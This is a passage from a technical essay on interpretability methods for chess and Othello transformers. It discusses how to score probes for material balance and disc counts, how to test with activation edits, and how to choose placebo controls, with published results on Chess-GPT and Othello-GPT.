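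The size of this leak depends on how the researcher scores the probe. A test set might contain 100 positions, half after White's moves and half after Black's. Material is level in 50. In 40, one side has a lasting advantage of 3, equally often White or Black. In the other 10, an exchange is half finished, and the player who has just captured is 3 ahead.

The average balance is +0.3 after White's moves and −0.3 after Black's, so parity explains a variance of 0.09 out of a total of 4.5, an $R^2$ of 0.02. But if the probe only has to name the player who is ahead, in the 50 positions where someone is, naming the player who has just moved scores 60%. This rule is right in all 10 of the half-finished exchanges and in 20 of the other 40 positions. It could score much higher among positions right after a capture.

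Labelling the balance as own minus opponent's material removes the information in parity, because the player to move is 0.3 behind on average after either side's move. A recent capture still indicates that the player to move is probably behind.

Karvonen and colleagues read the network only before White's moves, which holds parity fixed but skews the sample toward positions where Black is ahead. The example game would contribute the −3 after 6...Bxf3 but not the +1 after 2.exd5. Always answering "Black is ahead" would be right in 60% of the unequal positions.

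Half-finished exchanges also make it unclear whether the exact material count is the right feature to test. After 6...Bxf3 the label is −3, but no sensible player would consider White a piece down. A network might represent the balance it expects after the recapture, and that would count as an error for a probe trained on exact labels. When McGrath and colleagues probed for Stockfish's total score, they found the largest errors in such positions. The simplest remedy is to evaluate the probe separately on positions right after a capture and on quieter ones.

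### Three ways to score the probe

Scoring material balance as a number with $R^2$ uses all the information in the label, but squaring the errors gives a few lopsided positions a lot of influence. Missing a queen adds as much squared error as missing a single pawn in each of 81 positions. Average absolute error gives large errors less weight, but it can be low even when the predictions ignore the board. If 80% of positions are level and the rest differ by one pawn, always answering 0 is off by only 0.2 pawns on average.

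Recording only the sign of the material balance, meaning who is ahead, limits the influence of extreme positions but makes capture counting look more accurate. In the example game, the player with more captures is ahead at both points where the counts differ, and material is level whenever the counts are equal, so counting captures gives the right answer for all four rows of the table without using piece values. "Level" should be a separate answer because many positions are level.

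In positions where White and Black have made the same number of captures and nobody has promoted, the difference in captures is always zero, so it predicts nothing. Most exchanges are also complete in these positions, which weakens the parity leak. Both games that begin 1.b3 belong in this set.

The third score is the most informative, but it needs a balanced set of positions. Many positions with level counts are also level in material, so a probe could do well by always answering 0. At each ply number, the set should have equal numbers of positions where the player to move is ahead, level and behind. A cue predictor still has to be fitted to this set, because which pieces made the captures, and on which squares, may help predict the balance.

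### The published evidence for move-sequence models

Almost no published work probes move-sequence models for material balance. Karvonen probed Chess-GPT for the piece on each square and for the players' skill, but not for material. The one clear example seems to be a student project, *ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026), which uses a different network from Karvonen's despite the similar name.

Gillin trained a 12-layer transformer with about 88 million parameters on roughly 40,000 Lichess games in UCI notation. At each layer, one linear probe predicted the material balance, measured in pawns, and 12 more predicted the number of pieces of each type and colour. The balance probes had a low average error, and their accuracy varied across layers in the same way as that of the probes for piece locations, which were most accurate in the early middle layers.

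That result is what one would expect if the network tracks the board, but it is weak evidence. Gillin reports neither an untrained baseline nor the error of a predictor based on simple cues. The project also used average absolute error, the measure on which a probe that always predicts values close to 0 looks best. The network could not have relied on counting "x" signs, though, because UCI notation does not mark captures.

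The pattern across layers may be similar because the probe itself adds up the pieces, as a probe for disc difference could in Othello. Gillin calls material difference a simplified version of the piece-location task.

### Disc counts in Othello

The total number of discs in Othello is worthless as a target because it depends only on the move count. After $n$ moves,

$$\text{Black's discs}+\text{White's discs}=n+4$$

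The difference in discs, $D$ (Black's minus White's), is a better target but still reveals the move count in part. Subtracting twice White's discs from both sides of the equation gives

$$D=n+4-2\times\text{White's discs}$$

so $D$ is odd exactly when $n$ is odd. Asking a probe whether the difference is odd or even would test nothing but parity.

The size of the difference does depend on flips. A move that flips $f$ discs gives the mover one new disc, takes $f$ from the opponent and adds them to the mover's own, so it shifts the difference by $1+2f$ in the mover's favour. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so the shift is at least 3. Adding up all the moves gives

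$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(1+2f_i)$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if Black made move $i$ and −1 if White did.

If nobody has passed and $n$ is even, each player has placed the same number of discs, so the ones cancel and the difference is twice the number of flips by Black minus twice the number by White. Counting who placed each disc is then useless for finding the difference. For example, in the matched pair of four-move games used earlier, the difference is 0 after one game and +2 after the other.

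Parity affects disc difference more strongly than material balance, because every Othello move shifts the disc count in the mover's favour, while most chess moves capture nothing. If a move flips two discs on average, the difference shifts by about five discs toward the mover each time. As in chess, own-minus-opponent labels remove most of this effect, and comparing positions at the same ply number removes all of it.

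*Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a study of perfect play that uses 6×6 Othello, gives final scores from the perspective of the side to move and adds any empty squares to the winner's margin. A label taken from these scores can therefore differ in both sign and size from the disc difference on the board.

Even with correct labels, the disc difference is still a poor target for a network trained on random games. Probing for the owner of each occupied square tests more directly whether the network tracks flips.

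### A procedure for material balance

1. Choose the piece values and label the balance as own minus opponent's. Check the script against the table for the example game.
2. Replay every game and record, after each complete move, the balance, both players' capture counts, any promotions and the number of plies since the last capture.
3. Build a set of positions with level capture counts, no promotions and no capture in the last two plies. Balance it at each ply number, and keep the training and test games apart.
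4. Fit predictors to the cues, on this set and on ordinary positions, to get a floor for each.
5. Fit the same linear probe to the trained network and to an untrained copy, and compute the share of the headroom each recovers.

As with side to move, the balanced set is needed for fitting the probe as well as for testing it.

| Ordinary positions | Level capture counts | Untrained network, level counts | Most likely explanation |
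|---|---|---|---|
| Above the floor | At the floor | At the floor | The probe relies on something like a count of captures |
| Above the floor | Well above the floor | At the floor | The trained network tracks which pieces are gone |
| Above the floor | Well above the floor | Equally high | The cues are incomplete, or the probe does the work |
| At the floor | At the floor | At the floor | The probe lacks data, the labels have the wrong perspective, or the network doesn't store the balance linearly |

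A recovered share of 0.9 on the positions with level counts, compared with a share near 0 for the untrained network, would be strong evidence that a move-sequence model tracks captured pieces by type, but it would not show that the model adds up their values.

Chess-GPT would very likely pass this test. Karvonen's best piece probes are 99.6% accurate across the 64 squares, which means about one mistake in every four positions, so adding up the pieces they find would usually give the right balance. The material probe therefore adds little for a network that researchers have already probed square by square. It is more useful as a quick first test of a new network, because it needs only one probe per layer, while probing the full board needs 64.

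## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A probe for a feature can beat every baseline and pass every matched-pair test even if the feature has no effect on the network's moves. Those checks rule out simpler explanations for the probe's score, but they don't show that later layers use the information the probe reads.

Networks can store information they don't need at the moment. For example, the transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained on Othello tracked squares that had no bearing on the next move. Cao and colleagues can read rule violations from Othello-GPT's activations with the ply number held fixed, but they leave it to future work to test whether pushing the activations toward an illegal move makes the network predict one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when several descriptions of the game can be read from the activations,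 a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

An intervention, or edit, directly tests whether the model uses the feature. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, keeps the list of moves the same, and checks whether the model's predictions fit the new board.

### Editing one disc

The edit starts from a trained linear probe. If $w$ holds the probe's weights for "mine" on a square, the edited activations are

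$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the "mine" direction turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction erases it. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

Only the model's predicted moves can show whether later layers use the edited direction. The probe's score for "mine" rises by a fixed amount either way, since $w\cdot x' = w\cdot x+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$, so a higher score is not evidence that the edit worked.

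For example, after Black plays F4 and White plays F3 in Othello, Black has discs on D4, E5 and F4, and White has discs on D5, E4 and F3. It is Black's turn. The edit changes E4 from "yours" to "mine".

| Board | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Real, with a white disc on E4 | C5, D6, E3, F2 |
| Edited, with a black disc on E4 | C5, C6, D6, F2, G2 |

E3 stops being legal because it flanked only E4. With a black disc now on E4, C6 becomes legal because it would enclose D5, and G2 becomes legal because it would enclose F3.

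Nanda and colleagues score an edit by taking the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board (5 here). They count the illegal moves in that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, a perfect network would list the four moves that are legal on the real board and one other. This would usually count as four errors on the edited board, because the list would contain two illegal moves, E3 and the extra one, and omit two legal moves, C6 and G2.

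A test case is useful only if the edit should change the legal moves, because otherwise an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* checks this for every case, and also checks that the edited board has no isolated groups of discs, which could never arise in play.

### Results in Othello

Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction at every layer, in 1,000 positions for each kind of edit:

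| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Average errors, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move in the top $N$ takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors thus means that at most 5% of the edited positions had any error, and an average of 0.02 means at most 1%.

Li and colleagues had earlier edited the same network with a nonlinear probe, changing the activations in many small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. Their method scores 0.12 for changing the owner and 0.11 for erasing. A single addition is at least as effective, and is better evidence because it tests one direction that the researcher chose in advance, while a search over many steps can arrive at almost any set of activations.

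In May 2026, Lee and colleagues repeated the edits on 1,000 new cases and got close to zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once. For each test case, they tried every combination of ten strengths per changed square, which makes 1,000 attempts when three squares change. If they kept the best attempt, the result shows how well the edits can work when the strength is tuned to each case, but not how well they work at a fixed strength. In chess, Karvonen found that choosing the strength separately for each move raised the success rate from 92% to about 98%. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the strength on a separate set of positions and keeping it fixed during the test.

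A successful edit doesn't show that the probe found exactly the direction the network uses, because a roughly correct direction seems to be enough. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with variants of it. In one variant, flanked discs disappear instead of flipping, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Directions from the probe for ordinary Othello edited the variant's board nearly as well as directions fitted to the variant, although the average cosine similarity between the two sets was only about 0.67.

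### Flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues also used a probe to detect whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Its F1 score rose from about 75 at the first layer they measured to 97 at the sixth. They then picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction from the network's activations, to see whether it would predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The subtraction reduced the average number of errors in predicting those moves from 1.69 to 0.49.

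This is a 71% reduction, compared with 96% for changing a disc's owner directly. The 71% figure may also overstate the role of the "flipped" direction. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the move, so from the next player's side it is always "yours". The probe for flipped discs may have learned part of the "yours" direction for that square, in which case subtracting the "flipped" direction also changes the disc's owner.

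Nanda and colleagues compare this edit only with no edit at all. A better test would first remove the part that concerns ownership. If $w_f$ is the "flipped" direction and $u$ is the difference between the "yours" and "mine" directions for the same square, scaled to length 1, the edit would use

$$w_f-(w_f\cdot u)\,u$$

If this still changed the predicted moves as expected, the network would be using a record of flips and not just the current owner.

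### Deleting chess pieces

Karvonen tested edits on Chess-GPT in 5,000 positions. In each one, he found the piece the network was about to move and, without changing the game text, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on their own chess network with 498,058 edits. They measured how much probability the network gave to squares that could form part of a legal move. Another 403,848 edits used directions from sparse autoencoders. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the unedited score and 100% each edit closed.

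| Network and edit | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, edited | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 0.87 |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 0.84 |
| Davis and colleagues, linear probe | 41.0% | 88.8% | 0.81 |
| Davis and colleagues, autoencoder | 41.0% | about 41% | about 0 |

Davis and colleagues report 88% success for linear probe edits and 41% for autoencoder edits. The unedited network also scores 41%, so the autoencoder edits do almost nothing. That baseline is high because the network often has several reasonable moves available, and many of them remain legal when one piece disappears. The difference between autoencoder edits and no edit is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

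An edit could raise these scores just by making that piece's moves less likely, without removing the piece from the network's board. Karvonen's results on the original board help rule this out. After the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original one. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the square where the deleted pawn stood. An edit that only made the pawn's moves less likely would not produce moves like this.

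The edits also have side effects. After Karvonen deleted a pawn on c2, the probe read the other pawns less distinctly. This may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

Checking only whether the predicted moves are legal is also a fairly lenient test. In one example from Davis and colleagues, after 1.e4 d5, the network gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn. The edit moves two black pawns so that the board matches the position after 1.e4 e5. The e4 pawn is now blocked, and the network correctly stops moving it and gives 76% to moving the d2 pawn instead. That is legal, but most players continue with 2.Nf3 after 1.e4 e5. The network would probably do the same if it received those moves, so the edit seems to have changed which moves are legal without fully reproducing the other position. When an ordinary game can reach the edited board, a stricter test would compare the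 network's predictions after the edit with its predictions for that game.

### Which layers to edit

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network:

| Layer edited | Legal on the edited board | Change from no edit (41.0%), in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
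| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Edits at the first two layers damage the network, and an edit at the last layer comes too late to make much difference. The best single layer to edit is the fifth, although the probe is most accurate at the sixth.

In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, or that later layers undo the edit. If an edit at one layer doesn't change the predictions, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature.

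### Why a random direction is a weak control

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers often compare an edit with a random vector of the same length. Davis and colleagues found that the network's top choice stayed the same 98.75% of the time with the random vector, but only 0.05% of the time with the probe's direction.

This is less impressive than it looks. Suppose later layers read some direction $u$ of length 1, and $r$ is a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The typical overlap between them is

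$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(r\cdot u)^2\right]}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

which is about 0.036 for the 768-number vectors of this network. The random edit moves the activations along $u$ only about 1/28 as far as an edit along $u$ itself. Nearly any direction that means something to the network will therefore beat a random one, including a direction for the wrong feature.

The test by Davis and colleagues doesn't depend on this control alone, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves the network should treat as legal on the edited board. For features such as pins, forks or king safety, no rule determines exactly how the network's output should change, so the choice of control matters much more.

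### The pin study

A piece is pinned when it is the only piece between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen on the same line. Alignment is a simpler feature, which requires the long-range piece and the king to share a line, whatever stands between them.

The pin probe in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* beat the raw-board baseline and clearly outperformed both a probe on an untrained network and a probe with random labels. Shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the 270-million-parameter network's estimate of the position's value.

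The study then applied two stricter tests. The first was a placebo that shifted the activations by the same amount along a direction for alignment. It had a larger effect than the shift along the pin direction, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. The second test checked whether the network recommended a different move. The network rarely did, even though its value estimate often changed category.

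The two results are compatible because the network sorts its estimates into categories, and a small shift can move an estimate into another category without changing which move has the highest estimate. Suppose three moves have estimated winning chances of 62%, 55% and 50%, and the edit lowers each by 5 points. All three may change category, but the first move still has the highest estimate.

The size of the pin edit's effect no longer counts as evidence that the network uses pins in particular, since the alignment edit had a larger effect. But the placebo result doesn't show that the network ignores pins. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so the pin edit can't simply be a weaker version of the alignment edit. The network may use both features, and alignment may matter more because it also covers checks and discovered attacks.

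Measuring a more specific outcome would help. If the network uses pins, adding a pin on a knight should lower its estimates for that knight's moves and leave its estimates for other pieces' moves mostly unchanged. Adding the alignment direction should have a weaker effect of this kind.

The probe was also most accurate at a different layer from the one where the edits had their largest effect, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters. This mismatch alone isn't alarming, since Karvonen's successful edits showed a smaller one of the same kind.

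### A fork detector that wasn't one

*Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) describes a similar mistake made with a different method. It studies Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human play, by switching off individual attention heads. In 100 positions with a knight fork, switching off one head in the fifth layer lowered the network's score for the fork by 2.78 on average. Switching off any other head in that layer changed the score by no more than 0.14, so the one head looked like a fork detector.

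The controls showed otherwise:

| Move | Change in the move's score with the head off |
|---|---|
| Pawn forks king and queen | +0.10 |
| Knight attacks a queen without a real threat | +0.56 |
| Good knight move that attacks something | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that attacks something | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

The head hardly affects forks by pawns, but it does affect knight moves that aren't forks. It seems to make good knight moves more likely and bad ones less likely, and a knight fork of king and queen is just an especially good knight move. Comparing the head with other heads could not reveal this, because they were all tested on the same knight forks. The controls that worked changed one part of the feature at a time, either the piece or the quality of the move.

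### Choosing a placebo

An edit to the network's activations needs at least two controls. The first is an edit along a random direction, which tests whether any disturbance of that size would have a similar effect. The second is an edit along the direction for the nearest simpler feature, which tests whether the effect is specific to the feature being studied. Both controls should have the same vector length as the real edit and be applied at the same layers and positions.

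The nearest simpler feature is usually the definition with one condition removed.

| Feature | Placebo | Output that should separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of an Othello disc | Owner of a neighbouring disc | Moves that flank through the edited square |
| Disc just flipped | The disc's owner | Moves after removing the ownership part |
| Pin | King and long-range piece on one line | Estimates for the pinned piece's moves |
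| Knight fork | Good knight move that isn't a fork | Scores of forks compared with other good moves |
| Material balance | Difference in capture counts | Value estimates when captures are level but material isn't |

Material balance is the hardest of these to test in a move-sequence model, because being a rook ahead doesn't change which moves are legal. It is easier to test in a network like AlphaZero, which also estimates how well a player will do. Adding a queen's worth of material should raise that estimate much more than adding a pawn's worth.

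The effect also has to be measured on positions where the feature matters. Chawla and colleagues located a small circuit that determines which of two sets of Othello rules their network applies, and an average over ordinary positions would have made it look unimportant. Switching the circuit off lowered the total probability of legal moves slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only under the wrong rules more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

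The circuit was pushed toward each game on openings that are legal under both sets of rules. Ordinary Othello's share of the moves that distinguish the two games rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when the circuit was pushed toward it, and fell to 0.01 when the circuit was pushed the other way. The same interventions on the second most important attention head in the same layer, a good placebo, had no effect.

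### Legal moves without the full board

Even a successful edit doesn't show how much of the board the network needs. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. If the network worked out the board before the moves, the board should always be correct at an earlier layer. From about move 30, the endgame shortcuts mentioned earlier let the network get the moves right before the board, and this happens more often as the game goes on.

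Requiring all 64 squares to be correct might be too strict, because a mistake in a far corner needn't affect any legal move. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The correct moves still often appeared before the required squares were correct. Late in the game, a rough rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough to find legal moves.

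The network is also less reliable near the end of the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The board probes become less accurate too. Either the network stops tracking the board accurately because shortcuts work, or it uses shortcuts because tracking has become difficult.

Board edits still work in endgames, which is the best reply to this objection. In 1,000 positions after move 30, they reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Errors come in pairs, so at most 5.6% of those positions had any error after the edits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute a quick initial prediction and later layers correct it using the board.

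This reply convincingly counters the idea that late-game predictions ignore who owns each disc. It doesn't show that the network works out the whole board before choosing moves, because a shortcut that checks the neighbours of an empty square would also respond to an edit to one of those neighbours.

### One algorithm or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network updates the board by combining many separate rules, each covering a few squares, rather than by a single compact procedure. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers then correct the result.

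They found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that make some move legal. For 75.2% of these patterns, a single neuron in one of three later layers detected the pattern with an F1 score above 0.99. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early on. The network therefore uses the move number, a cue that researchers try to keep out of their probes.

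*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a larger scale. Short decision trees that took the board as input predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made a square legal. They used a very good control, the same square in positions where a different pattern made it legal.

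| Effect on the square's probability, all 60 squares | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, but the average drop is less than twice as large as in the control. Singh and colleagues report a five- to tenfold difference, but this is true of only some of their measures, mainly when they exclude the squares near the centre. In most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so local rules of this kind explain only part of its behaviour.

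Readers of the post by Lin and colleagues questioned whether a bag of rules differs from an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and running those checks all at once would look much like what Lin and colleagues found. Another reader pointed out that replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps, while Othello-GPT has eight layers. A transformer also can't reuse the same calculation to update its finished board from one move to the next. Something like many approximate rules working in parallel may be close to the best this design can do.

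The dispute has limited importance for probing, because local rules still depend on who owns particular discs, and the edits show that changing those owners changes the moves. The evidence for local rules does undermine the stronger claim that the network uses a single representation of the complete board.

Vafa and colleagues give another reason to doubt that claim. They retrained networks on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the game's state, and looked at how the networks extended the labels to new positions. Networks trained on Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Edits can't show whether a network uses more of the board than that, because researchers also score edits by legal moves and choose squares that affect those moves. A disc that doesn't affect the legal next moves is therefore never tested, even if a probe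 can read its colour perfectly.
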